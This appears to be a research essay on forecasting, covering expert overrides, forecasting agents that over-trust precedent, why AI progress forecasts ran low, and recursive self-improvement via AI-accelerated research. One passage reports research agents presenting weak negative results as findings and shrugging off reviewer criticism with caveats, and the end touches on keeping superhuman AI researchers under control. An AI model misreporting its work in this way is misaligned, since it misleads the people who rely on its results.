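Later work makes the benefit look smaller. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products, with large differences between datasets. It also found that correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) found that planners were poor at judging how large an upward adjustment should be. Its method minimizes planners' involvement and performs about as well as more traditional ones. So an override can fail even if the planner is right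 that something unusual will happen, because the planner may misjudge the size of the effect.

### AI agents that kept to a pattern too long

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents from large language models (LLMs), tests them on past events. Its benchmark has 1,417 yes-or-no questions about the last months of 2025, and the agents can search only web pages saved before the outcomes were known. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes three cases in which an agent relied too much on history. In all three, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026.

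The Council of the European Union amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. In each of two runs, the agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment between mid-October and the end of the year. None came until March 2026. The September package had been a complete overhaul, timed to meet a legal deadline in October, and after that the Council had little reason to act. The agent noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but dismissed the point because a pause would contradict "established patterns".

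In another case, the Argentine peso had lost 6.5% in five days, and the question was whether its fall would reach 8% by the end of the year. The agent gave this an 85% chance, although an election six days away could reverse the panic. The peso rose about 10% the day after the vote and ended the period down about 5%. The agent also gave only a 25% chance that New Yorkers would cast 1.3 million ballots for mayor, because they had not done so since 2001. The races since then had been uncompetitive, but the 2025 race was fiercely contested, and about 2.2 million people voted.

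The post's author reports seeing this error more often than the reverse, but gives no count. The cases come from a search through failed forecasts, so, like any list of famous failures, they leave out the forecasts that succeeded. Grove and Meehl similarly complain that clinicians remember the cases where an override would have prevented a mistake and forget those where it would have caused one.

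The accompanying paper, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the matter. Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 questions, roughly the 5% on which the agent scored worst and the 5% on which it did worst compared with a stronger agent that the team had built. Comparing the two agents limits hindsight bias, because the stronger one didn't know the outcomes either. The reviewers found significant reasoning errors in 24 cases. The paper lists several kinds of error, including relying too strictly on past rates after something had disrupted them, but gives no separate count for that kind. Even if all 24 were of that kind, they would make up 1.7% of all the questions. The true share could be higher, because the reviewers didn't look at questions where the agent scored well, possibly despite faulty reasoning.

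Broken patterns are probably also more common in the benchmark than in other forecasting, because very few of its questions can be answered well by extending a trend, according to FutureSearch.

In one case in the paper, the stronger agent did better by treating a bill as an exception. Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a recycling and waste bill in 2025 without holding it. The weaker agent gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year, after making 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure and none about the climate. The stronger agent gave it 70%, reasoning that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit and the government would want an achievement to present there. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

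Liptay and colleagues also had an AI model rank ten themes by their prominence in each agent's written reasoning. Reasons the forecast might be wrong were among the top three in 38% of the stronger agent's answers and under 10% of Opus 4.6's. Comparison with similar past cases was also slightly more prominent in the stronger agent's reasoning, at 39% against 34%, so it did not gain its accuracy by neglecting precedents. However, the team had given the stronger agent a fixed answer structure, which may explain part of both differences.

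### How often an exception call is right

The value of an exception call depends on how many cases are true exceptions to begin with. Suppose that 5% of cases are, and that a judge flags 80% of those and 20% of the ordinary ones. These figures are invented, but the judge they describe is fairly good. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 are true exceptions and the judge flags 40 of them. The other 950 are ordinary, and the judge flags 190. So 40 of the 230 flagged cases are true exceptions, or about 17%. In general,

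q = b × h ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here q is the chance that a flagged case is an exception, b is the share of all cases that are exceptions, h is the share of exceptions the judge flags, and f is the share of ordinary cases the judge flags.

| True exceptions (b) | Exceptions flagged (h) | Ordinary cases flagged (f) | Chance a flag is right (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% | 21% |
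| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Reducing false alarms does far more to make a judge's flags believable than raising the share of exceptions caught from 80% to 100%. If 5% of cases are exceptions and the judge catches 80% of them, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the judge flags fewer than about 4% of ordinary cases. This arithmetic is behind Grove and Meehl's high threshold.

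### Mixing two forecasts

A 17% chance is too small to justify replacing the usual forecast and too large to ignore, being more than three times the 5% the judge started with. The forecaster can use it as a weight:

forecast = q × (forecast if the mechanism operates) + (1 − q) × (usual forecast)

In a variation on the professor example, the sociologist has only heard that the professor seems tired of films. If he has given up the cinema, his chance of going is zero, and otherwise it is 84%. If the probability q that he has given it up is 17%, the combined forecast is about 70%.

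Recht proves that this is the right number. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster can't tell the members of a group apart, the probability with the best average score is the share of the group for whom the event happens. Among the 230 flagged cases, 40 people stay at home and 84% of the other 190 go, so 69% of the whole group goes.

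| Treatment of flagged cases | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | 84% | 0.23 |
| Override completely | 0% | 0.69 |
| Mix | 69% | 0.21 |

Mixing improves the forecast only slightly, but overriding it completely makes it much worse. Complete override beats ignoring the flag only when more than half of the flags are right. With a real hip cast, the flag is almost certainly right (q is close to 100%), so the mixed forecast is already close to zero and the broken leg needs no special rule.

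Mixing would also have reduced the error in the sanctions case. Suppose the agent had given a 50% chance that the September package had removed the reason for further amendments, and a 30% chance of another amendment if it had. Keeping the original 95% for the case where it had not, the mixed forecast is 63%. That is still on the wrong side of 50%, but its Brier score would have been 0.39 instead of 0.90.

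Forecasts of quantities need more care because an average can hide the risk of a very low outcome. The company with the new household device expected revenue of $6 billion at its planned price, or $0.6 billion if a rival cut the price tenfold. With a 17% chance of the rival, the average is about $5.1 billion, but neither outcome would produce that figure. If the company needs $3 billion to pay for its factory, it should plan for the 17% chance that it falls short.

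### From patients and products to a single technology

All of this evidence comes from predictions that people make many times. A technology forecast may be made only once, and forecasters often claim that their case is unique. Grove and Meehl answer a similar objection from clinicians by imagining a prisoner who must fire one of two revolvers at himself, one holding a single live round and the other five. He will choose the first, although he will fire only once. Probabilities are therefore useful for a single decision, but a technology forecaster, unlike the prisoner, doesn't know them.

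A technology forecaster also has no agreed formula to override. Grove and Meehl note that even a person's chance of dying within a year changes with the group an insurer compares him with. Meehl, then 75, had a damaged heart valve, which raised his risk, and walked five miles a day, which lowered it. An insurer has huge tables for the main groups, but a planner in 1967 had perhaps a dozen turnkey reactors and some coal plants to compare with, and choosing between them was itself a judgement. The finding that formulas beat experts therefore supports a usual forecast less strongly in technology than in medicine.

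Recht argues that formulas outperform experts when the question has a few possible answers, the data are machine-readable and researchers score the results on average. Formulas also depend on the future resembling the past. Recht notes that prediction rules lose accuracy as populations change, and that medical risk scores may stay in use for decades although they go out of date within years. Most studies in which formulas did better tested them on cases much like those used to build them, so these studies provide little evidence of how well people can recognise a real change in conditions.

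The rates in the arithmetic are uncertain too. Counts of past forecasts put the share overturned by one new mechanism anywhere from 2% to 40%. If a judge flags 80% of true exceptions and 20% of other cases, the chance that a flag is right is then anywhere from 8% to 73%. Nobody has measured those two flagging rates for technology forecasters either. Sales planners learn within weeks whether an adjustment worked, so a company can check their record. Meehl thought the only rational reply to a clinician who insists that a case is different was to count how often such claims have proved right. Few technology forecasters have made enough exception calls for anyone to do this.

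Meehl's conditions apply to technology forecasts better than the experiments' numbers do, because a forecaster can check the conditions for a single case. Komanoff based his override of the official reactor estimates on the costs of finished plants, which were objective, but the effect of future rules was open to dispute. The heat of processors in 2001 came closest to a broken leg, since engineers had measured it and nobody doubted the physics. They could still disagree about whether somebody would find a way round it, as engineers had before. The growth of e-book sales in 2010 was just as objective, but the prediction that it would end the printed book rested on a guess about what readers wanted.

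## How forecasts of AI have fared, and whether one mechanism explains the misses

Recent forecasts of AI have mostly underestimated its progress. The largest misses were in maths and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right, while forecasts of revenue and everyday use came closer. The leading explanation is a single mechanism, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers. It raised test scores a great deal, but extending the trend from just before it arrived would have given a forecast only slightly too low, so it can't account for the whole error.

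### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Several came from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. He compares his own answers there with those of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events).

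Superforecasters and the public underestimated the outcomes the most. Experts did better, but their forecasts were still too low. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
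| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
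| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | The scenario *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's maths and programming forecasts were both higher than the panel's average. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but models came within three percentage points of that more than three years early.

Forecasts about open problems in mathematics missed by more. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He says it had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October. He had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end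 of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his misses, and neither involves a new mechanism. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentage scores. A test score rises slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, so a rise from 2% to 4% reflects about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

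Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a formula with this property:

odds of a correct answer = e^(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and α sets how steeply scores rise. Steady growth in C multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor each year. If a model starts at 2% and its odds double every few months, it scores about 25% after four doublings. A forecaster who extended that rise in a straight line would predict about 47% after four more doublings, but the score would be 84%. Straight-line forecasts from low scores were therefore bound to be too low, even if capability kept growing at the same pace.

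The forecasters were also watching the same few companies over the same 18 months, so all these misses may amount to little more than one independent observation.

### Forecasts that came out too high

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades twelve well-known public predictions, and by mid-August it had settled five. Of those, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Google DeepMind's model won gold that year with 35 of 42 points.

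The other four had all expected too much.

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Todd and the Ledger seem to disagree about company leaders because they measure different things. If forecasts are marked right or wrong at their deadline, one that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. The Ledger also picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, whereas a panel answers whatever questions its organisers set.

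Three of the four failed forecasts were about how quickly people would hand over their work to AI, and the one success was about a maths contest. A model can pass a radiology exam long before a hospital is ready to dismiss its radiologists. Five verdicts are too few to establish a pattern, but Todd's results lean the same way. AI use at work was within two percentage points of the usual forecast, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

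### Computing power, efficiency and spending

To ask which part of the forecasts went wrong, we can split progress into three quantities:

effective computing power = spending on training × computing per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. Algorithmic efficiency is how capable a model becomes with a given number of FLOPs.

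Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability, then fitting

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the computing used in training, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family, Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from computing alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

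The value of k differed among the three families, and the plausible yearly gain ranges from a factor of 1 (no gain) to a factor of 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold.

The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms supplied about 0.30 of that, a little over half, which leaves 0.25 for computing power. By the formula, a gain of 0.25 would require the computing power used for training to grow about 4.5-fold a year. Because k is so uncertain, the share due to algorithms could be anything from a fifth to nine-tenths.

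Information from Anthropic points to the upper part of that range. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with under 10²⁶ FLOPs. Public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

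If outsiders believed that a model took ten times as much computing as it did, the formula led them to credit computing with 0.39 units of capability (0.168 × ln(10)) that came from algorithms. That is more than a year's algorithmic progress at Ho and colleagues' rate.

So of the components, outsiders most clearly underestimated algorithmic efficiency, and they overestimated computing, at least for Anthropic. Other companies may differ, since Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which helps pay for training, but mostly by less than they underestimated test scores.

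The split is imperfect because some algorithms help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% of the computing in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If a company adopts such a design while buying more chips, no formula can cleanly divide the improvement between the design and the chips.

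### A forecast from 2020

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, based on computing power, gave even odds of transformative AI by around 2050. In 2022, she moved the date to about 2040.

Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required roughly every two to three years, or about a fourfold saving over five years. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, the saving would be almost 7,800-fold, so Cotra's figure for this one component would have been about 2,000 times too low. This comparison is rough, because Ho and colleagues' rate may not hold as far back as 2020, and at the bottom of their range Cotra's figure would not have been too low at all.

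Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, later published readers' comments on the forecast under the heading "Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project." One reader had assumed that forecasters leaned towards early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI, but now thinks they were biased towards late dates.

The date is still in the future, but Cotra now expects a shorter wait. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that AI is already speeding up its own development.

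### Training by trial and reward

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code. Training then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely.

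Developers need only a large supply of problems and an easy, reliable way to check answers, so nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy. Maths and programming offer both, but managing a hospital ward offers neither. Models trained heavily in this way, called reasoning models, write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

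The best evidence for the mechanism is a set of models that did about equally well in pretraining and then diverged. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from Kaplan on Anthropic's own version of a capability index built by the research group Epoch AI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
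| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points with almost no change in pretraining loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan was arguing against a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to pace AI development by pretraining loss, so he had a reason to emphasize what loss doesn't measure. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the index scores come from tests run under varying settings. It is hard to attribute a 22-point gap to those differences, however.

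On Epoch AI's public version of the index, OpenAI's models gained about 10 points in the 26 months from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and about 18 in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and notes that the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

The pattern of Todd's misses fits too. Both forecasts he counts as clear misses concern tests whose answers a program can check. His forecasts of task length, use at work and revenue were within the ranges he gave.

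Todd deserves some credit for foresight. In March 2025 he named reinforcement learning as one of four drivers of progress, along with pretraining, the computing a model uses while answering, and software that lets models act as agents. He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But o1 was already six months old when he wrote this. Like Komanoff with safety rules, he predicted that a visible mechanism would continue, which is easier than predicting a new one.

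### Several causes at once

The timing of the 2024 acceleration fits reward training only loosely. Ho and colleagues date the acceleration to April, five months before OpenAI released the early version of o1. Their method could be off by a few months, or the acceleration could be a false positive, since the method reported one 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

Besides being trained differently, reasoning models use far more computing than earlier models to answer each question, and a model that works for longer gets more problems right. The 22-point gap combines the effects of the training and the extra computing. Pretraining also continued to help, since GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than GPT-4o, scored 10 points higher.

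Progress in pretraining then sped up sharply in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss, which OpenAI measured on its own code, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't have directly caused the speedup. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94% over roughly the same months. Broader measures of capability did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why.

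Companies were also doing research faster. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, as AP (2026) reported from an assessment by the independent evaluator METR. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that METR put 80% of the speed-up down to AI itself, and argues that the true share is under half because Anthropic also had far more computing for experiments. He uses a model in which

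research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If AI doubles the useful labour, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46, or by a factor of 2 if the company also doubles its computing. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings.

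### The AI forecasts against the three tests

A forecast counts as overturned by a single mechanism only if its other components came out roughly as expected. The AI forecasts fit this condition poorly, because revenue beat most forecasts, pretraining improved faster than its trend, and training used less computing than outsiders believed. Few of the forecasters Todd scored published component forecasts, so nobody can properly check how much each component contributed to the misses.

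If one component caused a miss, correcting it should also remove most of the error. Ho and colleagues ran a similar check. They extended the trend in capabilities from the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and compared it with the following year. The extended trend was only slightly too low, although they had deliberately picked the least favourable starting date. Reward training therefore probably explains a modest error in a trend forecast. The much larger errors on FrontierMath and in the 2024 survey need further explanation, such as forecasts that stayed below a trend already on record or that extrapolated percentages in a straight line.

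The last test is whether the precedents lacked the mechanism, and the answer depends on the date of the forecast. In 2023, the record of language models included negligible reward training on checkable tasks. By August 2025, when Todd joined the panel, reasoning models had been on sale for almost a year and held every recent record on Epoch AI's index. Forecasters by then were in much the same position as the chip makers of 2001, who had measurements of the heat and still expected the old trend to continue.

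## Which mechanism could dominate an AI forecast: four candidates tested against the past cases

People who study AI have proposed at least four mechanisms that could dominate a forecast made today. AI may speed up its own development. Safety rules may hold it back, as nuclear safety rules raised the cost of American reactors. Developers may run short of electricity, and organisations may change too slowly to make much use of what AI can do. The past cases suggest questions to ask about each candidate, although some critics think it is a mistake to look for a single dominant mechanism.

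### The argument that AI is different

People who warn about AI often answer historical objections by saying that AI is different. One critic of this habit gave several examples in 2026. If someone points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the reply is that a superintelligent machine would be far more capable than any population. If someone points out that no AI company has dismissed its programmers to buy more chips, the reply is that a slightly better system will get around whatever limits research now.

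The critic objects that no observation can count against a premise like this. Present systems don't test it, because it concerns future ones, and its defenders describe those so loosely that they can claim whatever differences from the precedents they need. The critic also thinks such arguments predict badly. Historians with full archives still disagree about how much the internet added to GDP, so pure reasoning about a machine nobody has built should do worse.

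Another participant replied that the spread of electricity and the internet is a good guide to how fast people will adopt AI, but a poor guide to whether AI can automate all mental work. The reason given was that there is a much clearer way for AI to do this than there was for television or the telephone.

The reply seems right up to a point. The critic doesn't count how often such arguments fail, and the counts of past forecasts are too loose to show it. But the complaint does apply to any mechanism that nobody can measure. Komanoff also argued that reactors were different, but readers could check his claim because he tied it to the costs of finished plants. Forecasting without a mechanism is no safer if the forecast rests on how the forecaster feels about the technology. At the start of 2026, a writer for the magazine The Argument reviewed predictions about AI for 2025 and found that those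 based on liking or disliking the technology had done badly.

### Five questions

The past cases suggest asking the following about any mechanism.

1. Which component does it change? The internet cut what advertisers paid newspapers per reader years before it cut the number of readers.
2. Can anybody already measure its driver, and is the driver growing? Komanoff could count the regulatory guides, and chip engineers knew their voltages.
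3. Do completed results show the effect? Finished reactors revealed a rise in costs that utilities' estimates for unfinished ones had hidden.
4. Is there a similar technology without the mechanism? Coal plants paid the same wages and interest rates as reactors but had steadier designs.
5. How large must the effect be to reverse the forecast? A reactor stopped being worth building once it cost about 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as a coal plant.

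Which mechanism could dominate depends on the forecast. A capability forecast estimates what AI will be able to do, based on spending on training, computing per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. A forecast of AI's effects on jobs or GDP also needs an estimate of how many people will use AI, and for how much of their work.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments. If this helps them build a better model sooner, and the better model helps even more with the next one, progress could keep accelerating. This mechanism, called recursive self-improvement, acts mainly on algorithmic efficiency, the component that outsiders have recently underestimated most.

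Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They define this as the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given only even odds of reaching it before 2029.

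The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen people. They found that Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

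If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, as METR guessed, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues use the same figure, although their own model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. A result that unlikely can mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement is too high, and they concluded that the model was wrong.

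The measurement may be unreliable. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' are. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also measured progress only on well-specified tasks, which leaves out much of what researchers do.

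Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that scores from public models alone are consistent with a single jump in 2026 and no lasting change of pace, but that scores including Anthropic's unreleased models are not. Outsiders therefore can't see the most important data for themselves. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

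The driver is uplift, or how much AI multiplies a researcher's work. Nobody can observe it directly, so analysts use surveys and counts of code. An earlier post by the AI Futures Project reports that, in surveys of Anthropic's staff, AI's speed-up of coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three and a half doublings. Kokotajlo nevertheless assumed one doubling every five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. He put full automation of coding at 20 times. Going from 4 to 20 takes about 2.7 more doublings, or 13 months at his rate.

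Staff probably overestimate their uplift from AI. In an earlier METR study, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. If the bias is steady, it has little effect on the number of doublings, so the trend is more reliable than the level, but the bias may change over time.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all share his assumptions, started from output instead. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the total uplift is

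8^0.5 = 2.83

The result hardly changes if coding and other work substitute for each other more or less easily. For example, if researchers could not replace thinking with extra code, they would shift their time towards thinking. They could then have produced eight times the code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time for everything else.

The count of code is less reliable than the algebra, because AI may use more lines to do the same job and researchers may write programs they would never have bothered to write before. Kwa estimates that if AI code is 1.8 times as long for the same job, the uplift drops to about 2. He still thinks the uplift is probably above 2, and his central estimate is around 2.5.

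The best objection to this candidate is that agents do the engineering of research well and the rest badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, one question at a time. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a major conference.

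Both agents completed all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested sensible ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. Each used less than half of its model budget. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

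Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. The models date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The result still fits Anthropic's statement in April that its own models sped up engineering much more than research judgement. It doesn't refute METR's finding, because a company can gain a lot from faster engineering while its staff still choose the experiments.

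AI research has no comparison group like the coal plants Komanoff used. Other AI developers are an imperfect comparison because they use AI in their research too. The lower speed-up across all developers might mean that the others gain less from AI, or only that Anthropic's older scores were inaccurate.

The AI Futures Project's record is also a reason for some caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that figure to 75%. Yet METR's figure for the AI-driven speed-up, if correct, is five months ahead of the same scenario. Both findings can be right only if AI's contribution to research has grown faster than the group expected while its visible results have come more slowly.

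### What doubling the speed of research would do

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If research ran at twice the speed, and gains scaled with it exactly, a year would hold two ordinary years of progress:

6² = 36

If research runs at s times its normal speed, the year's gain is 6^s. Doubling the speed would therefore multiply the gain by six, from 6 to 36, which is why this candidate worries people.

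Scarce computing power shrinks this number. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI that doubles useful labour doesn't supply more chips. In Tadepalli's model, doubling labour alone makes s equal to 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the year's gain is 6^1.46, or about 14.

Diminishing returns shrink it again. Suppose that each time efficiency doubles, the next improvement of the same proportion takes 2^d times as much work. In ordinary years, growth in staff and chips offsets this. But if researchers get ahead of the usual trend by a factor a, the work becomes a^d times harder than usual, and progress slows to s ÷ a^d times its normal rate. Solving this for one year gives

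gain = 6 × (s − (s − 1) × 6^(−d))^(1/d)

The last column of the table converts each gain into overall capability, using Ho and colleagues' finding that algorithms supply a little over half of the yearly rise and computing power supplies the rest.

| Assumption | Research speed at the start (s) | Difficulty (d) | Efficiency gain in a year | Growth in capability, compared with usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
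| Ordinary year | 1 | any | 6× | 1.0 |
| Speed doubles, nothing else changes | 2 | 0 | 36× | 1.5 |
| Speed doubles, ideas get somewhat harder | 2 | 0.5 | 15× | 1.3 |
| Speed doubles, ideas get much harder | 2 | 1 | 11× | 1.2 |
| Only labour doubles | 1.46 | 0 | 14× | 1.3 |
| Only labour doubles, ideas get much harder | 1.46 | 1 | 8× | 1.1 |

When d is 1, a single doubling of research speed can never put efficiency more than twofold ahead of its trend, which is equal to less than five months of ordinary progress. So the size of the first speed-up matters less than whether the resulting gains speed up research further. If every doubling of efficiency also doubled the useful labour that AI supplies, research speed would rise by a factor of 1.46 each time while difficulty rose by a factor of 2^d, so progress would keep accelerating only if d were below 0.55. More capable models would also do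 better work, which would raise that limit. Nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of d for current research.

The table also shows the uplift needed to produce what METR measured. If algorithms supply a share m of progress in capability, and computing keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress must run 1 + 1/m times as fast to double the overall rate. That is 2.8 times as fast with Ho and colleagues' share and 2.1 times with a share of nine-tenths.

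Cotra similarly calculates that research must become 2 to 3 times faster to double the growth of capability as a whole. If labour and computing matter equally in research, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 times after several months of increasingly hard ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Kwa's equivalent figure is only 3.5 times, because he asks what would double the speed of research alone.

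The two calculations make METR's estimate both harder to accept and more alarming. Either Anthropic's researchers got several times more done, well above Kwa's estimate from code a few months earlier, or the index overstates the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues accept the larger uplift. Anthropic seems to take the possibility seriously, since according to Cotra it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning line, though it agrees that their risk of catastrophe was low.

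### Safety rules and public reaction

The precedent for this candidate is nuclear power, where rules multiplied through the 1970s and surged after the accident at Three Mile Island. AI could follow the same course if an accident frightened enough people. Lifland and colleagues favor a version of this course, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think no company is on track to keep a superhuman AI researcher under control.

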